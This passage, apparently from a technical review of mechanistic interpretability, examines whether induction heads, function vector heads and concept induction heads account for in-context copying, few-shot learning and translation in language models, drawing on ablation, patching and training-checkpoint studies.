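There is a little direct evidence for this kind of fuzziness. In the two-layer models that Adam Scherlis's group examined, the copying half of the induction head also promoted some tokens similar in meaning to the one it attended to. For large models, matching by similarity remains a hypothesis, since Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer heads in models with multilayer perceptrons. In the blog post *some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher who had worked on interpretability at Redwood Research complains that many people wrongly believe researchers have already worked out the mechanism in larger models.

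Even perfect matching by similarity would not explain every kind of translation. In the temple example, the head can use the English sentence to predict what comes next, but a few-shot prompt such as "dog: chien, cat: chat, house:" has no equivalent text to follow. The closest earlier match for "house:" is "cat:" or "dog:", so a head that matches and copies would promote "chat" or "chien". To produce "maison", the model has to infer from the examples that the task is translation, then translate a new word. The translation head is therefore weak evidence about few-shot translation, even though both abilities are called translation.

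### What "the same mechanism" could mean

Someone who credits copying and translation to the same mechanism may mean any of three things, and these have different implications for timing.

The strongest claim is that the same heads perform both copying and translation. Olsson and colleagues argue this for their translation head, which also passes the test on random tokens. If a head and the rest of the model stopped changing once the head formed, both abilities would have to appear together. But one can still lag behind the other, because earlier layers may take longer to represent meaning, later layers may take longer to use the head's output, and the head itself continues to train. An explanation of a lag therefore has to identify what changed after the head formed.

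A weaker claim is that the two abilities use the same match-and-copy operation, perhaps in different heads that work on different representations. A head that matches on meaning could then form long after one that matches on tokens, and ablating one might leave the other intact. Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a mechanism and the components that carry it out. They found that the texts that most influenced one induction head had about ten times as much effect on other induction heads as on non-induction heads, which suggests that the same training signal drives all induction heads. However, they selected these heads by the usual test on repeated random tokens, so the result doesn't show that heads for translation respond to that signal too.

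Heads that pass this test can still behave differently. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) examined induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B using prompts where the same token appeared more than once, followed by different tokens. Some heads favored the most recent of these following tokens, others favored the first, and for some the result depended on the preceding tokens.

The remaining possibility is that the heads for the later ability develop out of earlier induction heads. The later ability would then lag because the induction heads have to form first. Ablating induction heads in the finished model might not reveal this dependence, because the later heads may no longer behave like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt observed that some heads score highly for induction early in training and acquire a different function later, although they acknowledge that these heads might instead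 combine several functions.

The development of one head from another is easiest to see in models that developers enlarge during training by duplicating layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) traces individual heads in 3-billion-parameter models of this kind. Most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training began as copies of early induction heads and then trained further. In a model grown four layers at a time, strong heads recurred at the same position in layers separated by multiples of four. A model trained at full depth from the start showed no comparable pattern. Because the copied heads still do induction, these results show that one head can develop from another, but not that a copying head can develop into a translation head.

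### The argument from simultaneous onset

The three example heads make it plausible that induction heads can do more than copy. The claim that they account for most in-context learning relies heavily on timing, and the argument has five premises:

1. Induction heads form in a short window early in training.
2. The token-loss difference makes most of its rise in the same window.
3. This coincidence occurs in too many models to be an accident.
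4. The heads cause the rise, rather than some other change causing both.
5. The token-loss difference stands for in-context learning in general, including abilities such as translation.

For the small models, the coincidence in time is well established, because Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens. For the full-scale models, they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each at twice as many training steps as the one before. In the full-scale models with up to 16 layers, the checkpoints nearest the window were therefore at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous. A sharp rise can also be the sum of many gradual changes. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction heads and only their combined effect looked abrupt.

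The coincidence is unlikely to be pure accident, although the 34 models are not 34 independent tests, because models trained on the same dataset received the same texts in the same order. But the coincidence also appeared in small models that Olsson and colleagues trained only on books.

A common cause is harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the window may be when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to form together. The one-layer models with smeared keys show that the jump can occur without this, but not how much other mechanisms contribute in deeper models. One candidate is heads that follow grammatical relations, which Barez and colleagues note can specialise in the same window. *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes another, heads in the small version of GPT-2 that depend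 heavily on context but score low for induction.

The last premise, that the token-loss difference stands for abilities such as translation, would be in doubt if translation appeared long after the window. Induction heads could still have caused the entire rise in the token-loss difference, but the rise would have happened without translation, so its timing would be no reason to credit them with translation. Olsson and colleagues tracked prefix matching and the token-loss difference through training, but not when their translation head began to translate.

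However, a lag would not prove that the heads play no part in translation, because the task-demand and composition explanations also predict a lag. Şahin and colleagues tested the heads' role by discouraging copying throughout training and checking whether abstractive abilities still developed.

Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence that induction heads play a main role in large models as correlational. They also consider the case stronger for the window than for the end of training. The token-loss difference stays near 0.4 nats after the window, but the loss at position 50 keeps falling, so maintaining that difference probably requires harder and harder predictions at position 500. New mechanisms could take over those predictions without visibly changing the difference. Larger models also have more heads, and Olsson and colleagues allow that, above some size, other heads that build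 on earlier layers could together contribute more than induction heads do.

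## Few-shot tasks and function vector heads in the Pythia models

The function vector head, or FV head, is one candidate for these other heads. Its output represents the task that a few-shot prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word, and can make the model do that task in a different prompt. FV heads could therefore help with abstractive tasks, including translation from examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared FV heads with induction heads in 12 fully trained models, then tracked both through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints.

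### How to find a function vector

Todd and colleagues first tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They ran it on few-shot prompts for antonyms, averaged its internal state at the last token in layer 12 of 28, and added this average to its state on prompts that contained only a new word. The model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time, so the averaged state contained information about the task.

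To find the heads that supply this information, they patched the average output of one head at a time into prompts with shuffled answers. Let $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ be the average output of head $h$ at the last token of intact prompts for task $t$. Let $\tilde p$ be a prompt from $\tilde P_t$, the shuffled prompts for that task, and let $y$ be the right answer to its query. The FV score of the head is its average effect on the probability of that answer:

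$$\text{FV}(h)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_t}\Big[P\big(y\mid\tilde p,\;a_h:=\bar a_h^{\,t}\big)-P\big(y\mid\tilde p\big)\Big]$$

The score is a mean over all the tasks in $T$, so heads that help with many tasks tend to score higher than heads that matter for only one.

The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of its 448 heads. They added the vector about a third of the way through the layers and measured accuracy, in per cent:

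| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English–French translation. They cover only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact examples, so 57.5% means that the vector alone reproduced more than half of GPT-J's few-shot successes.

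The vector can't contain the answer, because the same vector works for different words. It also has much less effect when added in a late layer, which suggests that later layers use it to work out the answer. An FV head therefore contributes only part of a few-shot ability, and the rest of the model has to supply the French word.

At the end of a few-shot prompt, FV heads attend mainly to the answers in the solved examples, as an induction head would if it matched the final colon with earlier ones. But Todd and colleagues found that some FV heads did not show this prefix-matching pattern on other texts with repeated tokens.

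### Two kinds of head in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In each model they took the 2% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores as the induction heads, and the 2% with the highest FV scores as the FV heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models, and 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five.

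The groups are small, so these percentages can mislead. The largest Pythia model has 1,024 heads, with about 20 in each group. An overlap of 5% to 15% would be one to three heads. Two unrelated groups of that size would share 0.4 heads on average. The smallest model has only 48 heads, so each group has about one head, and finding no overlap between them means little.

The two scores are also correlated. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were at a similar percentile for FV score. Among 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, which is too low for the top 2% but well above the typical head. On average, FV heads were in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

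To find out which heads few-shot tasks depend on, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, ranked by either FV score or induction score. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to calculate the FV scores, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. Ablating FV heads reduced accuracy the most. Ablating induction heads reduced it less, though still more than ablating random heads, and the difference between FV and induction heads shrank as more heads were ablated.

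The correlation between the scores could explain this convergence. Removing the top 20 induction heads leaves in place an FV head that ranks 80th for induction, but removing the top 100 takes it out too, and the resulting loss of accuracy looks like evidence for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations with exclusion, sparing the top 2% of FV heads when they ablated induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated FV heads.

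This changed the result for induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them now lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered it a lot, and the difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. Their effects were similar only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

In the seven models with no overlap, the exclusion control corrects only ablations that go beyond the top 2% of heads.

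Exclusion also can't show which function of a shared head matters, because ablating a head removes everything it does. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the apparent contribution of induction heads came from heads with both properties, but the task may have depended on the induction those heads perform.

The two scores also select for different things. A high FV score means that a head's output helped produce correct few-shot answers, while the prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends in random text. The FV score should therefore be a better guide to few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The ablations are good evidence that the heads researchers usually call induction heads are not the main source of few-shot ability in these fully trained models, but they are weaker evidence against looser forms of matching and copying.

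### Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference

When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured Olsson and colleagues' token-loss difference, ablating induction heads had more effect than ablating FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure. Losing the induction heads harms the use of distant context in ordinary text but has little effect on few-shot tasks, which is roughly what the misattribution explanation predicts.

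A replication from October 2026, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, helps explain why the measures disagree. It applies the same ablations, with exclusion, to three 3-billion-parameter-class models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One is a standard model, one grew during training by duplicating layers, and one runs a block of layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

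The same experiment measured the damage at each position in a text, with 9% of the heads ablated. The damage from removing FV heads appeared early and then largely levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Subtracting a late loss from an early one cancels any damage that is equal at both positions, as these invented numbers show:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
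|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Without FV heads | 3.10 | 2.70 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 2.95 | 2.70 | 0.25 |

In this example, both ablations do the same harm at token 500, but only one affects the difference. FV heads can therefore be important for ordinary text even if removing them hardly changes the measure. In the standard 3-billion-parameter model, removing them did more harm than removing induction heads even late in the text.

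As these models trained, their few-shot performance improved, but the token-loss difference fell because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of late ones.

In the replication, however, removing induction heads at the larger ablation sizes hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. The importance of these heads may depend on how a model is built, even when its size and training data stay nearly the same.

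### The case that induction heads are essential

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared the effect with removing random heads from the same layers. Many of their tasks required the model to tell sequences with a pattern, labelled "Foo", from random sequences, labelled "Bar". In another task, the two labels stood for two kinds of word pair, fruit with animal and furniture with profession. These are the accuracies of Llama-3-8B after ten examples, in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

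| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (A B A B) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (A B B B) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (A B C B A) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

Removing about ten of the model's 1,024 heads destroyed most of its ability on the letter patterns. The effects were usually smaller in InternLM2-20B. For example, its accuracy on repetition fell from 88.1% to 73.4% when Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% of heads.

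They also tested ordinary classification tasks. Because a model can often classify the sentiment of a review correctly without any examples, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to separate subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B eliminated 63.8% of the improvement, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%.

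Crosbie and Shutova did not control for FV scores, so some of the ten heads may also have been FV heads. But if Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, only one or two of the ten would be among its top FV heads, and the overlap could explain the collapse only if those heads caused most of it. That is possible, but the difference in tasks may matter as much. The letter-pattern tasks are extractive, since every answer is "Foo" or "Bar", which suits a head that matches and copies. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks are abstractive.

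In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed a similar token earlier, such as the labels after previous colons. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when they removed the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually fell further. They take this as evidence that the heads depend on the induction pattern. However, FV heads also attend to the answers in earlier examples, so blocking that attention would impair them too.

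Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, suggest that some heads push the model towards the set of possible labels, while others push it towards the right label over the other labels. In Llama3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20% for the first function but only at about the top 50% for the second. Induction heads might therefore matter mainly for making the model answer with a label at all.

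This doesn't explain the results on letter patterns. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so losing the information about which labels were possible wouldn't have lowered the model's accuracy. A fall to about 50% means that the model was choosing between the two labels at about chance level.

Ablating a group of heads together can also hide their individual effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) examined heads sensitive to the labels in few-shot prompts, using three Pythia models and two kinds of numerical rule. Some of these heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. In Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups had almost no net effect.

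Wang did not test ordinary induction heads in this way, and the models were not very good at the tasks. On one task, where guessing gives 50%, Pythia-410M was right 54.6% of the time, and removing the suppressing heads raised this to 61.4%. Still, a group of heads whose removal changes little may have strong effects that cancel out. This could in principle explain Yin and Steinhardt's result for induction heads.

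### Induction over roles instead of tokens

Completing an abstract pattern may require a form of induction that the prefix-matching test doesn't detect. Given "cat hill cat, pen moon pen, sun tree", a model should continue with "sun". A literal induction head can't produce this prediction, because "tree" has not appeared earlier in the prompt. The model has to infer that the third word of each example repeats the first.

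Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B completes such patterns, which follow either an ABA or an ABB rule. They propose that the model does this in three stages. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers represent the role of each example's last word, such as "same as the first". Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use these roles to predict the role of the missing word. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the word with that role, in this case "sun".

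They identified symbolic induction heads by patching between two prompts with different rules but the same correct answer. If a head carried only the answer word, patching its output from one prompt into the other would change nothing. If it carried the rule, the model would apply the wrong rule and switch to the other word in the unfinished example.

Across all heads, the score from this test correlated only weakly with the prefix-matching score (0.13) but strongly with the FV score (0.82). Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads are distinct from standard induction heads and essentially the same as FV heads.

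The second correlation should be interpreted with some caution because the FV score was calculated on prompts with the same two rules. It shows that the two methods identify similar heads for this task, but these may not be the heads that help with translation or capital cities. Yin and Steinhardt also avoided relying on correlations across all heads in their own comparison, since most heads score low on both measures.

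Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the connection by intervening on Gemma 2-2B, a smaller open model. She summed the average outputs of 29 heads on ten-example prompts, scaled up the resulting vector, and added it to prompts with no examples. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 1% to 86%. With the vector added, accuracy was still 65% when she disabled the seven symbolic induction heads, but fell to 13% when she disabled the nine retrieval heads instead. On the ABB rule, disabling the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore replace most of what the symbolic induction heads contribute, but the model still needs the later retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word.

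The match between the two kinds of head may not hold for other tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines addition in which every answer is one too high, so that 2 + 2 gives 5. Six heads appear to infer the extra "+1" from the examples and apply it to the new sum, and this process is an abstract form of induction. None were among the model's FV heads. The paper suggests the six heads belong to a broader FV mechanism and become active only in tasks with several steps.

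These results make the distinction between copying and representing a task less clear. FV heads may carry out a kind of induction over roles even if they do poorly on random repeated tokens. If so, Olsson and colleagues were right that an abstract version of induction completes patterns, but wrong to expect it in the heads that copy. Concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of words, may be another set of heads that performs the same operation.

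### The order of appearance in training

Yin and Steinhardt tested eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. The average prefix-matching score of the top 2% of heads rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, then levelled off or declined slightly. The average FV score began to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training.

The order is more certain than the size of this lag. Eight checkpoints are too few to date either onset precisely, and a gradual increase has no obvious starting point. Yin and Steinhardt describe FV heads as emerging "substantially later" in their text but "slightly later" in a graph caption. FV heads also appeared after induction heads in the 2026 replication, but its checkpoints were too far apart to show when the first induction heads formed.

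In every Pythia model, few-shot accuracy began to rise before FV heads appeared, at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and it continued to rise gradually. If FV heads are the main source of few-shot ability, something else must have produced the gains between steps 1,000 and 16,000.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contributed to the initial rise and FV heads to the later improvement. Their ablations are consistent with this, but they ran them on fully trained models. A more direct test would be to ablate the induction heads at a checkpoint between the two onsets and check whether few-shot accuracy disappears, but they don't report one.

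The early gains may also have come from only some of the tasks. Of the 45 tasks, 13 are extractive, and in some others, such as judging sentiment, a model can get some answers right by repeating a label. These tasks could start to raise the average while the model still could not translate. Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to the examples, and Yin and Steinhardt did not subtract each checkpoint's accuracy without them.

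Another possibility is that FV heads existed before their scores rose. The score measures how much a head raises the probability of the right answer, so it depends on whether the rest of the model can produce that answer. Suppose a head multiplies the odds of the right answer by five at two checkpoints. At the earlier checkpoint, the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, a gain of 0.04. At the later one, when the model has learned more words, it rises from 0.20 to 0.56, a gain of 0.36. The head's FV score is about nine times as high at the later checkpoint, even though its effect on the odds is the same.

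Part of the lag between the two kinds of head could therefore reflect slower learning elsewhere in the model. To check this, one could test whether the outputs of heads that later become FV heads already distinguish tasks at, say, step 4,000. If they do, the model at that stage is more likely to be missing knowledge or a later component than a representation of the task.

### Whether FV heads grow out of induction heads

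Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads during training. Many that ended as strong FV heads had high prefix-matching scores early on, comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. As training continued, their prefix-matching scores fell and their FV scores rose. Yet Yin and Steinhardt also report finding no induction heads that developed a substantial FV score.

These two statements sound contradictory, but they are about different heads. Yin and Steinhardt grouped heads by their final scores and then looked back. Three invented heads show how this works:

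| Head | Prefix matching, step 1,000 | Prefix matching, final | FV score, final | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | FV |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Induction |
| R | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | FV |

Head P was once an induction head, so it counts as an FV head that evolved from one. Head Q counts as a dedicated induction head because it never acquires the FV function. If it had changed as P did, it would be in the FV group. The absence of conversions among dedicated induction heads is therefore largely a result of the grouping, and it doesn't show that an induction head at step 1,000 cannot become an FV head. What distinguishes P from Q at that stage is unknown.

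Yin and Steinhardt also never saw the opposite change, in which a strong FV head became an induction head. The timing makes this less informative, because induction scores had already levelled off by the time FV scores began to rise.

They offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this account, the model learns the simpler mechanism first, and some heads then replace it with one that is better at few-shot tasks. This fits the history of heads like P and the small effect of removing dedicated induction heads from finished models. It doesn't explain heads like R, which become FV heads without ever scoring high for induction.

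The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. The prefix-matching score of a head like P would then fall because its attention serves several purposes, even though it still does some induction. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads outside the top 2% for induction still does great damage, so heads that do little induction must be important.

That objection is weaker than it looks. In a model with 1,024 heads, the control spares only about 20, while the typical FV head ranks somewhere between 50th and 100th for induction. Many of the supposedly pure FV heads would therefore still rank above 90% of heads for induction. But a head can rank high and still have a low score. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, so a head at the 95th percentile in that model would fall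 below this common cut-off.

In the 3-billion-parameter model that grew by duplicating layers, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in one layer of the original four-layer model, while six of the twelve strongest FV heads descended from two heads in the next layer. The main lines of descent were therefore separate, but this does not rule out the first conjecture, because the ancestors of the FV heads could have done induction for a time before changing.

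Neither conjecture establishes that FV heads need an induction stage. A head could pass through one only because prefix matching is easy to learn and useful early in training, and might have become an FV head without that stage. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to test this. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar test by discouraging copying throughout training, and FV heads still formed.

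## Word translation after copying

FV heads can indicate that a prompt calls for translation into French, but the model also has to carry over the meaning of the particular word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified heads that do this by copying the meaning of a whole word, and called them concept induction heads. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, which is enough for literal copying. If translation needs concept induction heads and these take longer to develop, that could explain why translation appears later than copying.

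### How to tell the two kinds of head apart

Feucht and colleagues give every head two scores, both based on activation patching. In one example, the word "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The intact prompt is a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a new line with the same random tokens followed by "w". A model that copies will continue with "ax". In the corrupted prompt, they replace everything before the new line with other random tokens, which leaves nothing to copy. They then record one head's output at the last random token before the second "w" in the intact prompt, and insert it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.

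A head that copies one token at a time would promote "w" at that position, and the prompt supplies "w" anyway. If the inserted output makes "ax" more likely one position later, the head must have carried information about more than the next token. The concept copying score of head $h$ is its average effect on this second token:

$$\text{Concept}(h)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big[P\big(c_2\mid\tilde p_c,\;a_h:=a_h^{c}\big)-P\big(c_2\mid\tilde p_c\big)\Big]$$

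Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word or name $c$, $\tilde p_c$ is the corrupted prompt, and $a_h^{c}$ is the head's output on the intact prompt. The set $C$ contains 1,024 names and terms from a collection of factual statements. For the token copying score, random tokens replace the word, and the score is the average effect on the first random token, $r_1$.

In Llama-2-7B, even the head with the highest concept copying score raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point. The next highest score is about a tenth of that. The effects may be small partly because the information can reach the next position only through later layers. The score is therefore more useful for ranking heads than for estimating how much each contributes. As a check, Feucht and colleagues measured the same effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest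 effects were at most a third as large, which suggests that the top concept heads copy meaningful units rather than arbitrary strings.

Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. For example, when Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its top token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while its top concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word. Earlier research had found that models tend to assemble the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, so a head that copies meanings should attend there. The usual prefix-matching score counts only attention to the next token, so it can miss such a head completely.

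The division is not strict, since the head with the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7B also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a word. But in all four models they studied (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B), heads that scored high on one measure did not tend to score high on the other.

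### Damage to copying and damage to translation

To test what each kind of head does, Feucht and colleagues gave the models vocabulary lists. One prompt has ten numbered French words, ending with "saumons", and then the English translations of the first nine. After the number 10, the model should write "salmon". A literal induction head would match this "10" with the earlier one and make the French word more likely. A concept head could use the same match but copy the meaning, which later layers would express in English. Other lists asked for synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, including copies of nonsense made from random tokens. They excluded translation pairs that begin with the same token, so that literal copying could not count as a correct translation.

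They then mean-ablated the heads with the highest token copying scores, and separately those with the highest concept copying scores. The results for Llama-2-7B were these:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Hardly changes |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Hardly change | Get much worse |
| Copying English words | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

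Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. It is better evidence for separate mechanisms than a single impairment, which might only mean that the impaired task is harder. A model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them token by token or by meaning. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B and asked it to repeat a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. They compare this to a form of dyslexia in which a patient read "canary" as "parrot".

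The dissociation is less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two functions may not have fully separated because Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. If so, the separation in Llama-2-7B developed late in training, and a model with less training might use the same heads for both tasks. In Llama-2-7B itself, ablating the concept heads harmed translation less when the French words were single tokens, perhaps because copying a token and copying a meaning are then nearly the same operation.

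Without its token induction heads, Llama-2-7B can no longer copy nonsense but can still translate, as the misattribution explanation predicts. However, concept heads also find an earlier item and copy something from it, so they fit Olsson and colleagues' formula for abstract induction.

### Meaning and language

In a few-shot translation prompt, unlike in a vocabulary list, the word to translate comes just before the answer and has no earlier copy, so it is less obvious that induction is involved. Feucht and colleagues tested what concept heads contribute to such prompts, using a patching method from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). They gave Llama-2-7B five examples of translation from Spanish into Italian, followed by a new Spanish word, such as the one for "child". They recorded the outputs of the top concept heads and inserted them while the model was translating a different word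 from Japanese into Chinese.

The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". The inserted outputs changed the answer's meaning but not its language, so they must have represented "child" in a form the model could express in Chinese, even though they came from a prompt with no Chinese. The effect was strongest with 80 heads, about 8% of the total.

Patching FV heads had the opposite effect. When Feucht and colleagues inserted these heads' outputs from French–English prompts into German–Russian prompts, the model kept the meaning of the German word but gave it in English. The evidence for this effect is less consistent, because inserting FV outputs from Spanish–Italian prompts into Japanese–Chinese ones did not make the model answer in Italian. The two groups of heads also overlap, since the top concept head in each Llama model is its top FV head.

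Still, the experiments suggest that a model translates by combining at least two signals, one for the meaning and one for the language or task. Ablating either group damages translation. *Separating Tongue from Thought* reports that Llama 2 7B determines the output language before the concept, which also suggests separate steps. Early in training, a model could therefore fail to translate because it lacks either signal, or because its later layers can't yet turn the two into a word.

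Feucht and colleagues found that some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token copying scores early in training, before they became concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Yin and Steinhardt similarly traced FV heads back to heads with high prefix-matching scores. The evidence for concept heads is somewhat stronger, because the token copying score measures a head's effect on the output and not just its attention, so these heads did promote the next token before they specialised in meanings.

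Concept heads also developed in a model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little reward for copying, which suggests that a stage of token copying isn't necessary. That model translated slightly better than a normally trained one (6.1% against 4.3%).

### Copying and translation in one training run

Tracking individual heads does not show when the model itself begins to translate. To find out, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages. Half of the text was English, and the rest was split equally among French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The training data included no collections of translated texts, although some matching sentences occurred by chance. The researchers saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens, over a run of 37 billion tokens.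 With the spacing that Liu and colleagues used, the whole run would have produced one or two checkpoints.

At each checkpoint, the model translated 100 words in all 72 directions between the languages, after seeing five examples for each translation. The words included nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of varying frequency. Körner and colleagues divided the 7,200 word pairs by how many tokens the two words share. In 4.4% of pairs the words are identical, such as "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. Another 18.5% share some tokens, and 77.1% share none.

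This division matters because a model that always repeated the source word would score 4.4% without translating anything. By the end of training, the model got about 90% of the identical pairs right, which contributed about four percentage points to its 32.1% overall accuracy. Words that share no tokens are a better test because copying can't supply any part of the answer.

As a measure of copying, Körner and colleagues used prompts in the same format but with the same language on both sides, so that the model had only to repeat each word. They call this task repetition. The main events came in this order:

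| Billions of tokens | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.7 | Copying an answer from the examples peaks, at 33.6% of outputs in the translation task |
| 7.5 | Copying the source word becomes more common than copying from the examples |
| 9.5 | Accuracy on repetition reaches 94.1% |
| About 11 | First correct translations of words that share no tokens |
| 37 | Training ends, with translation accuracy at 32.1% |

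The size of the lag depends on the criterion. The first correct translations without shared tokens appeared only 1.5 billion tokens, or about eight checkpoints, after repetition reached 94.1% accuracy. But a few correct answers are a much lower standard than 94.1%. If the threshold is 50% for both tasks, the lag is more than 27 billion tokens, because repetition passed 50% by 9.5 billion tokens at the latest and translation had not passed it at 37 billion.

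Körner and colleagues divide training into Phase I and Phase II at the point where the model first translates words that share no tokens with their translations. They based this boundary on the model's answers, not on a change they had found inside the model, and they point out that other test words or training texts might move it. The model may also have made earlier progress towards the right answers that did not show up in its accuracy.

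These results come from a single training run, which ended before the model had finished improving. EuroLLM, a model of about the same size trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 61.1% on the same test. The model from the single run translated 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at one or more checkpoints but only 32.1% at the last one, so the first correct translation of a word doesn't reliably show when the model learned it.

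How often the model had seen the words explains little of the order in which it learned to translate them. For each pair, Körner and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in the training texts and how often the two occurred close together. These three counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated a pair correctly. Such counts are a crude measure of what a model knows, but they should have predicted more if translation came later than copying mainly because the model needed more examples of each word.

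### The errors along the way

A single prompt can show how the model's errors changed. Körner and colleagues asked for the French translation of the German word "irrtümlich", which means "mistaken". Suppose that one of the five examples gives "champ" as the French for "Feld" (field). The possible answers then include these:

| Answer | Type | What is right about it |
|---|---|---|
| champ | Copied from an example | The language |
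| irrtümlich | Copied source word | The choice of word to work on |
| irréparable | Partly copied source word | The language and the choice of word to work on |
| erroné | Correct translation | Everything |

The model wrote "irréparable", which means "irreparable". It copied the first token of the German word, "irr", then completed it as a French word with the wrong meaning.

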